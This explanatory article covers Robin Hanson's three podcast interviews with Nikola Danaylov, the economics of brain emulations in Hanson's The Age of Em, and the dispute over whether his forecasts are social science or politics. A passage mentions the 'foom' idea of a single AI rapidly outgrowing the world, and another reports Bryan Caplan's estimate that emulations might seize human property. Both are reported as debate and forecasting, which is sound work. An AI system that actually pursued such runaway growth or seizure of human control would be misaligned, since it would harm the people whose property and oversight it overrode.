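# Robin Hanson's interviews with Nikola Danaylov on Singularity 1 on 1

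## What are the three interviews, and what record of them exists?

Nikola Danaylov, who runs a podcast from Toronto, interviewed Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, twice in February 2013 and once in October 2016. The podcast, then called Singularity 1 on 1 and now Singularity.FM, covers artificial intelligence and the technological singularity, a disputed term for a sharp break in history that new technology might cause. Hanson is known in that field for a long forecast about brain emulations (computer copies of particular human brains) and the economy they would create. Danaylov liked Hanson but disliked his forecast. Their second interview turned into an argument over whether such a forecast is social science, which both men continued in writing.

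### The guest and the host

Hanson came to economics late. According to the long biography in *Robin Hanson* (Danaylov, 2013), the page for the first interview, he took two master's degrees at the University of Chicago in 1984, one in physics and one in the philosophy of science. He then spent nine years working on artificial intelligence, Bayesian statistics (the mathematics of revising a belief as evidence comes in) and hypertext publishing, partly at Lockheed and NASA and partly on his own. He received his doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology in 1997. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, says he was a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and *Robin Hanson*, a contributor note in the magazine Reason, dates his AI work to 1984 to 1993. He had therefore been out of AI research for about twenty years when he spoke to Danaylov.

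Economists know him better for his work on prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. He has worked on them since 1988 and helped design the first one inside a company, at Xanadu in 1990. That background helps explain why, in these conversations, he treats the future as something people can guess at well or badly, and thinks most people hardly try.

Danaylov holds degrees in political science from the University of Toronto and York University, according to Mind Matters' *Peering Into the Future with Nikola Danaylov*. He later finished a programme at Singularity University, an unaccredited school founded by Peter Diamandis and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He had also studied some economics, but more than a decade before he met Hanson, and he blamed that gap for his trouble keeping up. On the podcast he calls himself "Socrates", partly as a joke. In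 a 2023 episode note, reproduced on Play Podcasts' *Singularity.FM*, he writes that he wants to be a gadfly to his listeners and a midwife to their best ideas, two images that Plato used for the original Socrates.

### The first interview, 2 February 2013

Danaylov posted the first conversation as "Robin Hanson: Details Matter… And For That You Need Social Science". It is episode 89 in the show's own list, Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast*. The first half of the title comes from Hanson's closing message. Danaylov lists the subjects as Hanson's range of interests, academics' failure to engage with the singularity, why cheap energy would not transform the economy, what Hanson means by "singularity", the two main paths to artificial intelligence, and the economics of brain emulations.

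That list gives the topics but hardly any of Hanson's answers. He had written about most of the topics before 2013, though, and those texts are a fair guide to what he probably argued.

In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson argues that it is very hard to say anything rigorous about the further future and that sloppy wishful thinkers seem to dominate discussion of it, so individual academics stay away to avoid looking like them. The public is still keenly interested, and most of the discussion ends up in science fiction.

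Hanson defines a singularity as an economist would, as a sudden, large rise in the rate at which the world economy grows. Other writers use the word for an "intelligence explosion", in which smart machines design smarter ones, or for whatever lies past the point where prediction fails. His June 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives the Industrial Revolution as an example. For most of the last 7,000 years world output doubled about every 900 years, then within a few centuries the doubling time fell to about 15 years, making growth some sixty times faster. By this definition a singularity has already happened, possibly more than once, and people can ask whether another is coming without a theory of superhuman minds. Hanson had already tied a singularity to explosive growth in a June 1998 article, where he guessed from historical trends that the world might reach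 it in roughly another century and a half, according to his summary in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*.

Cheap energy is the only subject for which Danaylov's list also gives the conclusion, which is that it would be no panacea, or even a major boost to the economy. In the 2008 essay, Hanson bases this on energy's share of economic activity in advanced countries, which is only "a small percentage", as are the shares of farming, mining, communications, transport and construction. He gives no exact figure for energy. If its share were 5 percent, for illustration, and it became free overnight while people used the same amount, the economy could produce about 5 percent more. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by about 4.7 percent a year, so free energy would provide a one-time gain equal to roughly one year of ordinary growth. If the share were 10 percent,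 the gain would equal a little over two years of growth.

The arithmetic rests on a general claim about diminishing returns. Because a complex system has many parts, a spectacular improvement in one of them usually does little for the whole. Hanson's example is the personal computer, whose power for a given price had been doubling every couple of years while people using word processors noticed only small improvements. He is equally unenthusiastic about radical nanotechnology, because it would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10 percent of US output. He expects the next jump in growth to come from machines that can do people's work, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly on wages.

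The argument is good evidence that free energy would not be a panacea, but weaker evidence that it would bring no surprises. The calculation above holds energy use fixed, whereas people with free energy would use far more of it and find new uses for it, so 5 percent is closer to a minimum than a maximum. Many historians also give coal a large part in the Industrial Revolution, which Hanson takes as his model of a singularity. He could reply that before coal, growing food and fodder and gathering firewood took up much of everyone's work, so energy in that broad sense was then a large share of the economy.

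Danaylov does not say what the "two major ways" to artificial intelligence are, but they are almost certainly the two that Hanson contrasts in the 2008 essay. One is to work out how a mind functions and write software that does the same. The other is to copy a brain without that understanding. As an example of the first, Hanson discusses Cyc, whose staff had by then spent 23 years entering millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge, mostly by hand. They hoped the program would eventually know enough to read for itself. Hanson thought Cyc was unlikely to succeed soon, and guessed that copying a brain was the best chance of getting advanced machine intelligence within a century.

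A brain emulation, or "em" in Hanson's shorthand, is a computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, technicians would scan the brain finely enough to record the place and type of every part of every neuron. Researchers would separately model how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. A computer would then run all those models together, wired as the scan shows. If the scan and models were accurate enough, the em would respond to any input as the original brain would have, and so behave as that person would. Hanson thinks an em could be conscious and have a will of its own, which is a large part of why his forecasts about the treatment of ems disturb people.

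Hanson expected fast enough computers and good enough scans within a few decades if trends continued, but thought the models of neuron parts might well take longer. He cited modest progress and wrote that there was still far to go. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland had modelled about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex in 2006, and a Stockholm group had simulated 8 million neurons in 2004. A human brain has about 86 billion.

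None of Danaylov's three episode pages mentions "foom", or local takeoff, a subject that readers who know Hanson from arguments about AI risk may expect. Foom is the idea that a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it soon outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson debated it at length in late 2008 with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the pages don't mention either, and those exchanges fill most of a book by the two men. Hanson still rejected the idea when AI Impacts, a research group, interviewed him in 2019. Foom may have come up when he and Danaylov discussed the two ways to AI, but Danaylov's list doesn't show that it did.

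### The second interview, 20 February 2013

Danaylov ended his first write-up with a plan to bring Hanson back and talk only about the book Hanson was writing on the economics of ems. He read the draft before the follow-up, which came eighteen days after the first interview, with three other guests in between, as episode 93, "Robin Hanson (part 2): Social Science or Extremist Politics in Disguise?!"

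Danaylov (2013), in *Robin Hanson (part 2)*, calls the conversation the most vigorous debate the show had ever had. This time he does not list the subjects discussed, but sets out his objections to the draft. They concern, among other things, private law and punishment, unequal voting power, and the deletion of ems who cannot pay for their storage. Most of these topics probably came up in the interview, but he wrote the objections after the recording and does not indicate which of them he put to Hanson on air.

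In his blog post *Is Social Science Extremist?*, Hanson confirms that he had recently done two interviews with Danaylov, "aka 'Socrates'", and quotes the complaint at length before replying to it.

### The third interview, October 2016

Oxford University Press published the finished book, *The Age of Em*, in June 2016. Hanson sent Danaylov a copy to review and discuss, and they recorded the third interview that autumn, titled "The Age of Em: Robin Hanson on Work ...".

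The page *The Age of Em* (Socrates, 2016), which Danaylov signed as "Socrates", again has no subject list. In it he gives a short, hostile review ("the best worst book I have read in a very long while") and says his opinion had not changed much since 2013. Hanson told him he seemed to be holding back during the interview. Danaylov admits that he was, and makes up for it in the review. The page therefore makes the conversation sound harsher than it was.

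On the same page, Danaylov hopes the scenario will stay remote and says Hanson put its chances at 1 in 1,000. He doesn't say whether Hanson gave that figure in the interview or elsewhere, or what it measures. It could be the chance that anyone ever builds ems, or the chance that the future matches a whole book of detailed guesses about them, which would be a very different estimate. The second reading fits better with the years Hanson put into the subject.

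### What can be checked

The dates and titles are well documented. Hanson's own list of media coverage, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes all three appearances under the heading for *The Age of Em*. His dates match Danaylov's for the two interviews in 2013, but he lists the third as 12 October 2016 and Danaylov gives 13 October. Danaylov's date is the safer one for his own post, since Hanson's list has obvious errors elsewhere, such as an Axios article dated 1959 and an *Atlantic* piece dated 1012. The difference could also arise if the video went up the evening before the web page. These are all posting dates, and neither man gives the recording dates.

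The subject list is original, although Danaylov edited both of the 2013 pages as late as June 2024. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reposted his text the day after the second interview appeared, and that repost, *Robin Hanson on Singularity 1 on 1 (Part 1 and 2)* (2013), has the same items in the same order.

It is much harder to check what Hanson said, because Danaylov supplies no transcripts. He offers every episode as an audio download and a video, and Singularity Weblog's *Robin Hanson*, the page that gathers his posts about Hanson, links to all three audio files. His 2017 book, *Conversations with the Future*, collects some of the podcast's interviews, but he doesn't name the guests in *Buy The Book*, so it is unclear whether any of the Hanson interviews are included. He quotes only a few short remarks from the interviews, without their context. The most striking,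 from the second interview, is that the Third Reich would be a democracy by now. Danaylov found the remark abhorrent and acknowledged that Hanson had made it in the heat of argument, but he didn't say what question Hanson was answering.

Hanson seems to have made no fourth appearance. Singularity Weblog has only three posts under his name, and the fifty newest items in the Play Podcasts directory, which run from July 2021 to May 2026, include none with him. Hanson's press list has an entry for June 2018, but the guest in that episode was the physicist Max Tegmark. Danaylov looks back "thirteen years" to the second interview in a note on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Robin Hanson (part 2)*. The note is unsigned but plainly his. In it he repeats his old objections and asks people to watch the debate and decide for themselves.

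## What would an economy of brain emulations look like, and why would it grow so fast?

Hanson's forecast starts from a comparison between copying a brain and moving old software to a new computer. Programmers routinely move software without understanding it by writing an emulator, a program that makes the new machine behave like the old one. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson made this comparison to the science journalist John Horgan and said that engineers copying a brain must know how each type of brain cell processes signals, but not why that works at higher levels of organisation.

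### Copying a brain without a theory of the mind

A sufficiently detailed scan and a good model of each cell type would be enough to emulate a person's brain. Nobody would have to program the person's memories or skills, because the scan would capture the wiring and cell states that store them.

In *If Uploads Come First*, which calls ems "uploads", Hanson (1994) argues from ordinary physics that good enough models of a brain must exist. The parts of a brain interact in limited ways, each part has a limited range of states, and the brain keeps working despite small disturbances. A model with small errors in each part should therefore still behave like the same person, much as someone remains the same person after a cup of coffee.

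The physicist Richard Jones doubts that models of cells will be enough to emulate a brain. Hanson quotes his objection in *Age of Em Criticism*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Chip designers make sure that only ones and zeros matter to the software, so someone emulating a chip can ignore the voltages and atoms underneath. The brain evolved, so Jones sees no reason to expect such a clean division in it. He thinks an emulation would have to model the molecules, including those that change a brain as it develops and learns.

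Hanson answers that he would rather trust brain scientists, who do find familiar design principles in brains, than a physicist's general scepticism. He also told Horgan that engineers have already built working replacements for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain. That is weak evidence on this point, because an artificial ear feeds signals to a brain that still does the learning, and Jones expects the molecules to matter for learning. Learning would also matter to employers, since an em that could not form new memories could do only short jobs. If Jones is right, ems would need much bigger computers and take longer to develop. Hanson accepts in a talk about *The Age of Em* that the date depends on how detailed the models must be, but he puts even the worst case at roughly a century.

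Hanson also assumes that owners can run, pause, copy or erase ems and change their speed, but don't know how to edit them. Ems therefore keep human personalities and motives, so he can apply economics and psychology to them.

### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. If she is indifferent to having a double, she will agree as long as the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what it could earn. When lawyers earn well above an em's living costs, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

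Each copy competes with the lawyers already at work, so pay falls a little. The lawyer keeps copying herself as long as pay is above her minimum. Other ems may refuse to copy themselves, but that makes little difference when one willing lawyer can fill every vacancy. Pay across the trade ends up near the lowest wage that any competent em will accept.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million human lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and that pay halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. An em lawyer costs $4,000 a year to run, including loan repayments, electricity and cooling, so the first copy earns $96,000 more than it costs. At 4 million lawyers, pay is $50,000 and copying is still very profitable. At 25 million, pay is $20,000, which might be the least a human lawyer can live on. Copying continues until there are 625 million lawyers and pay has fallen to $4,000, the cost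 of running an em. If better computers then cut that cost to $2,000, copying starts again and continues until pay falls to $2,000.

Total pay in this example rises from $100 billion to $2.5 trillion while each lawyer's pay falls by 96 percent. The total depends on the invented demand for lawyers, but the wage at which copying stops does not. Hanson (2012) made the same point about total pay in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk he gave at the Singularity Summit the year before he first spoke to Danaylov. When a questioner wondered how wages could fall in a booming economy, he answered that the number of workers grows much faster than wages fall.

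The lawyer's minimum would fall as well. Lenders would look for ems who are content with a hard life, because they are the most likely to repay, and after many rounds of copying most ems would descend from such people. Wages would then fall to subsistence, which for an em is mainly the cost of hardware, energy and cooling. On Econlib, Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason, quotes a passage from the book in which Hanson calls this outcome "Malthusian". Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Hanson adds that talented workers would lose most of their extra pay. Firms could copy the best lawyer as easily as any janitor, so they would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

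Hanson says this result requires that enough capable ems be willing to copy themselves and that they not band together to keep wages up. One reviewer, Neerav Kingsland, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo. Hanson replied that through most of history before industry, an extra worker added very little output despite taboos against having children. Almost all ems would have to obey a taboo for it to work, since the few who ignored it could supply the whole market.

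As long as an em earns more than it costs to run, someone profits by making another. The economist Peter St Onge could not believe that the value of humanlike work would ever fall as low as an em's tiny running cost. If it did not, the growing number of ems would bid up the price of energy and space until the cost rose to meet pay. It is less clear how close the two would get. Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed the book, wanted to know whether wages would be 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence.

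Regulation is a more serious threat to the argument. Hanson concedes in his talk about the book that if governments everywhere limited copying, the few ems could all be rich. He thinks such limits would require intrusive population control worldwide. In his IEEE Spectrum essay, he argues that anything less would produce a huge black market, because cheap workers would be worth so much. The black market may be easier to police than he suggests, since millions of ems would need buildings full of computers and a lot of electricity. Rivalry between countries is harder to deal with, because a single country that allowed copying could outgrow all the others.

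In the 2012 talk, Hanson started from a competitive, lightly regulated economy because economists forecast that kind best. He does not predict that there will be no regulation, so his forecast of subsistence wages describes what happens if nobody manages to prevent them.

### Who gains and who loses

Owners of capital gain most, especially those who own land or firms that build, supply and maintain the machines. Humans own all of this at the start, so Hanson expects them to become very rich as a group. If an investment doubled every month along with the economy, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year, because twelve doublings multiply it by 4,096.

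People who depend on wages lose their income. An em's wage is far below the cost of keeping a human body alive, so a person can't compete by accepting lower pay. Ems are also unusually close substitutes for people. Hanson told Paula Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that humans and traditional machines differ so much that each can be better at many jobs, but an em that is much better at any job is probably better at most of them.

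In his talk about the book, Hanson says that people who have no assets, insurance or sharing arrangement when this happens will run out of money and starve. Some societies have made such arrangements in the past and others haven't, and he expects the same again. He told Gizmodo that people without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans". In 1994 he advised readers to diversify, if possible by trading part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. He also proposed a tax on ems and copies to compensate the losers, but admitted that governments often fail to make such deals.

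Human wages are less certain to fall than em wages. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson's early paper modeling an economy with intelligent machines, allows for customers who insist on being served by a human. If they keep spending a fixed share of their income on such service, human wages rise with the economy. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending on factors such as the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

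Caplan accepts the forecast for em wages. In *What the Future Holds*, on Bet On It, he reports that he and Hanson nearly agree that humans will live well above subsistence while intelligent machines earn only enough to subsist. He is less sure that humans would keep their property. In his critique for Econlib (2016), he supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing it, and calculates a risk of about 40 percent per calendar year. That figure assumes roughly a hundred em generations a year. If ems ran at Hanson's typical speed, a thousand times human speed, and a generation lasted thirty years, there would be about 33 generations a year, and the annual risk would still be about 15 percent. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", based on ems relying on the same legal and financial institutions as humans.

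### What speed costs

An em's owner can make it think faster by giving it more hardware. To simulate a thousand seconds of thought in one second, a computer must do a thousand times as many operations in that second as it would at normal speed, which takes about a thousand times as much equipment and power. This works because brain cells all work at once, so engineers can spread the simulation across more processors. In the 2012 talk, Hanson assumes that cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, up to about ten million times human speed.

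If an em costs the invented $4,000 a year to run, one running a thousand times faster would cost $4 million a year but do a thousand years' work in that time, so each year of work would still cost $4,000. Retirement would also be cheap, because an em that slowed to 1 percent of its working speed would cost 1 percent as much to run. Fast ems would change management too. Hanson describes a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. A single em running 21 times faster could replace the top 21 bosses for about the same money, and the meetings among those bosses would no longer be needed.

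Hanson guesses that a typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed. If it ran much slower, its job would change before it had made much use of its training, and if it ran much faster, it would notice delays in communicating with its colleagues. By his figures, an em at 16 times human speed can chat without a noticeable delay with anyone within about 1,000 kilometres, but at a thousand times human speed that distance falls to about 16 kilometres. Ems would therefore crowd into a few dense cities, where the fastest would pay the highest rents, so speed would cost somewhat more than the simple rule implies.

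### Why growth would speed up

Factories can make machines quickly, but people take many years to raise and train. Extra machines add little without people to use them, so in Hanson's view the slow supply of workers holds back the whole economy. If factories could make workers too, workers and machines could multiply together. Most of the output would go to what ems need to exist, such as computers, power, cooling and buildings. The price of computing has also long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, and a larger em economy would spend more on improving computing.

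The early model puts numbers on this. Its steady growth rate is

growth = (a + h × n + c × p) / (1 − k − c)

Here *a* is the growth of general technology, *n* is the growth of the human population, and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. The other letters are weights for human labour (*h*), computers (*c*) and all other capital (*k*). A weight of 0.25 means that 1 percent more of that input raises output by 0.25 percent.

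Hanson sets *a* at 1 percent and *n* at 1.5 percent, and assumes computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35 percent. With weights of 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital, growth is 4.3 percent a year and output doubles in 16 years, about as fast as it did when he wrote. Once machines can do all human work, labour's weight moves to computers, raising theirs to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 percent a year and output doubles every 18 months, because falling computer prices now affect more than a quarter of production and investors can build up almost every input.

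Later work supports the general idea. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results are fragile, because even slightly diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to ordinary levels. The objection has less force against Hanson's model, which already assumes diminishing returns but depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If they halved every four years, the same formula would give growth of about 25 percent a year, and output would double in just under three years.

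Even the 18-month figure is much longer than the one-month doubling time in *The Age of Em*. Hanson's variant in which technology improves with experience can produce growth that keeps accelerating, but it doesn't specifically imply doubling every month. He based the one-month figure mainly on history.

### The growth-mode argument

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a series of them to estimates of world output over two million years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to study output rather than population over so long a span. In one version he added the modes together, but in the version he prefers, each new mode can take over suddenly or gradually. The speed-ups below are ratios of his doubling times,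 and the last row applies them to the industrial era.

| | Modes added together | Hanson's preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging doubles every | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming doubles every | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry doubles every | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Speed-up, foraging to farming | 267 times | 246 times |
| Speed-up, farming to industry | 57 times | 144 times |
| Next doubling time after a similar jump | 3 weeks to 3 months | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

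Hanson's published ranges don't all start from the same doubling time. In the IEEE Spectrum essay he says that a jump of 60 to 250 times would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months. A week to a month is about right only if industry's doubling time is 6.3 years. For the book he chose a doubling time of a month, which is a 180-fold jump from 15 years and falls between the two earlier jumps in size.

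The 6.3-year doubling time is itself doubtful. Hanson's curve approaches it only in the long run, and the economy has never grown that fast. His preferred version has industry becoming the larger part of the economy in 2020, which implies world growth of about 5.5 percent a year by then, but actual growth has been nearer 3 percent. The version that adds modes together fits well only with an extra mode, doubling every 58 years, between farming and industry. If that was a real growth mode, some past jumps were only 15-fold or 4-fold, and a similar jump would make the next doubling time one year or four years. The same data can therefore support estimates of the next doubling time from nine days to four years.

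Hanson's early data are thin, with only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC and output figures calculated from population. He tested both versions on data up to 1900. The version that adds the modes together forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version forecast only 22-fold. But the preferred version's estimate of industry's eventual doubling time hardly changed, so he trusts the method more for speeds than for dates. His dates for the next jump vary widely. It is already overdue if every era lasts for a similar number of doublings, but a comparison with the earlier growth of animal brains puts it at about 2075.

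Other researchers read the same history as one long acceleration. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the idea, dating from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. Hanson had tried a curve of this kind, but it fitted worse than his model of separate jumps, with an average error of 10 percent against less than 2, and it predicted infinite output in 2004. The worse fit is no surprise, because the curve had far fewer adjustable numbers. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson welcomes archaeological finds that suggest farming villages developed gradually, but those finds fit a continuous acceleration just as well. If growth did accelerate continuously, ems could still set off very fast growth by removing the limit on the number of workers, but past jumps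 would give no guide to its speed.

Hanson admits the evidence is weak. In another version of the paper's abstract, he says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. He defends using the pattern because there is so little other evidence.

Caplan thinks the monthly doubling is the book's "single craziest claim". Hanson had also supported it by pointing to 3D printers that can make half their own parts in about three days. Even if the other parts took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. Caplan replies that a whole economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson answers in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that growth has already jumped more than fiftyfold twice, each time in less time than the economy had previously taken to double. People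 could have pointed to bottlenecks before those jumps too.

In his reply to Hanson, Caplan says that faster growth meets more obstacles, and he puts the chance of monthly doubling, even if ems arrive, at one in a million at best. That is too confident for a process nobody has seen, especially since growth has jumped before. But the earlier jumps show only that huge jumps can happen, and the printer example leaves out the computer chips that ems run on, which are the hardest part to copy. A modern chip factory takes years to build. To double every month, an em economy would have to build such factories, and the power stations to supply them, in weeks.

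## Is Hanson's em economy social science or politics?

Unlike Caplan, who attacked Hanson's growth rates, Danaylov objected to the politics. He thought the draft he read in February 2013 contained laws and voting rules that no economist could have derived from economics.

### Danaylov's charge

According to Danaylov, the draft included social discrimination and collective punishment. Law would become completely private, from detecting crimes to judging and punishing them. Some ems would run a thousand times faster than others and have a thousand times as many votes. An em who couldn't pay for storage would face deletion, or replacement by an earlier backup. Danaylov compared this to shooting tenants who fall behind on the rent.

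He concluded that the details of Hanson's em economy reflect a libertarian bias, meaning a prior preference for markets and private contracts over government. He quotes a 2007 talk in which Hanson warned that bias is "much worse than you think", and applies the warning to Hanson himself. He also concluded that social science could never justify choices that are "profoundly ethical and political". These claims need different evidence. The second, if true, applies equally to socialist and libertarian economists, so it can't show that Hanson is biased.

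Most economists would accept something close to the general claim. They call claims about what happens "positive" and claims about what ought to happen "normative", and they follow David Hume in thinking that facts alone never yield an "ought". An economist can estimate how many flats landlords would withdraw if a city capped rents, but whether the city ought to cap them also depends on how much weight its sitting tenants deserve. Danaylov's principle is sound, but it counts against Hanson only if the draft recommended these arrangements. Danaylov wrote as if it had, calling them Hanson's "suggestions" and complaining that Hanson gave no justification for them.

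### Hanson's reply

Hanson took the complaint to be about prediction. In his blog post he reconstructs it in four steps:

1. Future social outcomes depend on billions of individual choices.
2. Ethical and political considerations are relevant to those choices.
3. People have free will, so such considerations can influence them.
4. Therefore nobody can predict social outcomes better than chance.

In Hanson's example, the argument implies that if letting some ems run faster than others violates equality, nobody could predict that it will happen. He is right that this is a bad argument. Drivers have free will and some have strong views about pollution, but economists can still predict that a steep fuel tax will reduce driving. Moral views can even help a forecaster, since a policy that most voters find disgusting is unlikely to pass.

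But Danaylov's post doesn't make the argument Hanson attributes to him. In writing, Danaylov asked for a justification, and Hanson responded by defending forecasting. Danaylov even quotes Hanson's claim in the draft that modest efforts have often given substantial insights into the future, and says he "absolutely" agrees. Hanson leaves that passage out when he quotes the post. He does hedge his reconstruction of the argument with "apparently", and Danaylov may have said something closer to it on air.

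Hanson then suggested that what Danaylov really disliked was a forecast of more inequality. He hadn't watched Danaylov's ninety or so other interviews, but he was fairly sure that Danaylov had accepted plenty of forecasts in them without objection. Hanson is probably partly right. If he had predicted equal votes and free storage, Danaylov would be unlikely to have asked how economics could justify them. But Danaylov could dislike the forecast and still be right that it was biased, and Hanson didn't answer that claim.

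Hanson also passes over the John Maynard Keynes passage that Danaylov opened with, about how economists' ideas influence people who think they are free of them. A forecast can affect the future even if its author recommends nothing. Readers who believe that nobody could limit the copying of ems are less likely to try to limit it. Hanson gave an example of such a forecast when he discussed the finished book with the writer Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. Fitch wondered whether contracts could require ems to leave Earth after a year and a half. "Yeah, that's just not going to work," Hanson answered, and he compared humans with the farmers whom industry had pushed to the margins. The comparison is a reason to expect that humans would be displaced, but it doesn't explain why such a contract would fail.

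Keynes's point is a reason to forecast carefully, but a poor one for avoiding grim forecasts altogether, since they can also prompt people to prevent the outcome or prepare for it. Hanson's advice to own assets as well as earn wages would make little sense to someone who didn't know why wages might collapse.

### Votes in proportion to speed

The voting rule shows how a forecast differs from a recommendation better than any other disputed detail. It addresses a real problem, because equal votes stop working when voters can copy themselves. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a being that can divide and merge at will, and so could split before an election to make sure its favourite won. *Artificial Persons* (2026) makes the more general point that "one person, one vote" assumes persons are discrete and easy to count.

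Differences in speed make the problem worse, because a slow em costs so little. Suppose again that an em costs $4,000 a year to run at human speed, and that cost rises in proportion to speed. Someone with $4 million a year to spend on votes could choose between these options:

| What $4 million a year buys | Votes if every em has one | Votes in proportion to speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 em at a thousand times human speed | 1 | 1,000 |
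| 1,000 ems at human speed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million ems at a thousandth of human speed | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If each em gets one vote, the way to win is to run many ems so slowly that they barely have time to think between elections. Weighting votes by speed removes any gain from making more copies or slowing them down.

As a forecast, the claim would be that em cities that hold elections will mostly weight votes by speed. To support it, Hanson would need evidence that copies would overwhelm elections in which every em had an equal vote, and that ems would prefer weighting by speed to alternatives such as giving one vote to each original human's whole set of copies, or making copies share the vote of the em they came from. Officials would also have to know how fast every em was running, or an em could buy extra speed on polling day.

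The historical evidence for weighted voting is mixed. Shareholders usually have one vote per share, and Prussia weighted votes by tax payments until 1918, so weighted voting can last. But democracies have since moved firmly towards equal votes. Hanson could reply that this happened because they were getting rich. He told Fitch that wealth has been the main cause of the liberal trend of recent centuries, and that near-subsistence wages would plausibly bring back more conservative values, though he called the assumption behind this "certainly questionable". Social scientists can at least use evidence to argue about all of these claims.

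As a recommendation, the claim would be that em cities ought to weight votes by speed. Judging it requires the same facts, plus a decision about what votes are for. An em running at a thousand times human speed experiences a thousand years in one calendar year. If votes protect people's interests while they live under a government, that em has far more at stake, and weighting by speed gives everyone the same voting power per year of experience. If equal votes express equal standing, giving one citizen a thousand votes is an insult to the others, even if it prevents cheating. Weighting also favours people with money, since another vote costs $4,000 a year in the example above.

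People disagree about these purposes even without ems. A commenter in *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, rejects two familiar defences of democracy, that equal votes are fair and that elections align rulers' interests with those of the ruled. Measuring em speeds would not settle that argument, so Danaylov is right here about the limits of economics.

In the chapter summaries on the book's website, Hanson writes that equal voting among ems "works badly" and that speed-weighted voting "seems feasible", though it needs intrusive monitoring. These are judgements about how well voting rules would work, not forecasts or recommendations. They become forecasts only if societies tend to adopt rules that work, and recommendations only for readers who want what those rules are meant to achieve.

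### What the published book contains

Most of the disputed subjects are still there in the summaries, which use the word "clan" for all the copies of one original human.

| Danaylov's objection in 2013 | Nearest passage in the chapter summaries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Social discrimination | The most successful clans discriminate against less common ones | Prediction |
| Collective punishment | Clans are units of legal liability | Prediction |
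| Private law and punishment | If law gets more efficient, it may use less prison and more blackmail, with betting markets on court outcomes | Conditional prediction |
| Votes by speed | Equal votes work badly; votes by speed seem feasible | Judgement of what would work |
| Deletion for unpaid storage | Most ems are temporary copies who end after a short task; slow retirement is very cheap | Prediction, with no mention of unpaid fees |

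Hanson keeps his recommendations for a late chapter. In its summary, he recommends speeding up the modelling of brain cells, encouraging people to diversify their investments, and mixing em and human institutions. The summary includes none of the arrangements that Danaylov attacked. Hanson told Fitch that he was trying to "be positive and not normative", and that his job was to say what is likely, not to make anyone like it.

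Hanson's wording sometimes blurs the line between prediction and advice. In *Rules*, the chapter on law, he writes that the em world "should be all the more eager" to choose institutions that stop cheaters from prospering. He means "should" as a prediction, as in "the train should be here by six", but an unfriendly reader could take it as advice. Danaylov's description of the draft uses "should" for both the faster ems and the deleted ones. Hanson is also not quite as neutral as he told Fitch. According to the summary of the late chapter, the em world does well by utilitarian standards because so many ems would find their lives worth living.

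Hanson expects ems to be able to afford a new archive copy every five minutes of their own time, so keeping one copy should cost little. At the invented prices above, an em could retire at a thousandth of human speed for $4 a year. Few ems would then need to die for lack of money. Danaylov's rent comparison is fair for an em who did and had no other copy. An em restored from a backup would lose only the time since the backup. Hanson says ems see the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember, but a debtor might not have made that choice.

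Hanson also argues that the details hardly matter. He told Fitch that readers could deny some of them, or assume the opposite, and most of the book would still hold. That is true of the swearing and group singing he expects among ems, but much less true of the voting rules, which Danaylov had good reason to call "no mere details". Subsistence wages depend on nobody restricting copying, and an electorate with one vote per original human might well restrict it. If votes were weighted by speed, most power would go to whoever pays for the most hardware, often the people who profit from copies.

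### Danaylov's later verdicts

In his 2016 review, signed as Socrates, Danaylov called the finished book "best" for Hanson's style and "worst" for its content. He described the em world as an "efficiency utopia" where votes and citizenship are for sale and leisure is taxed. He wrote that technology and economics are only a "how" and should never be a "why or a what".

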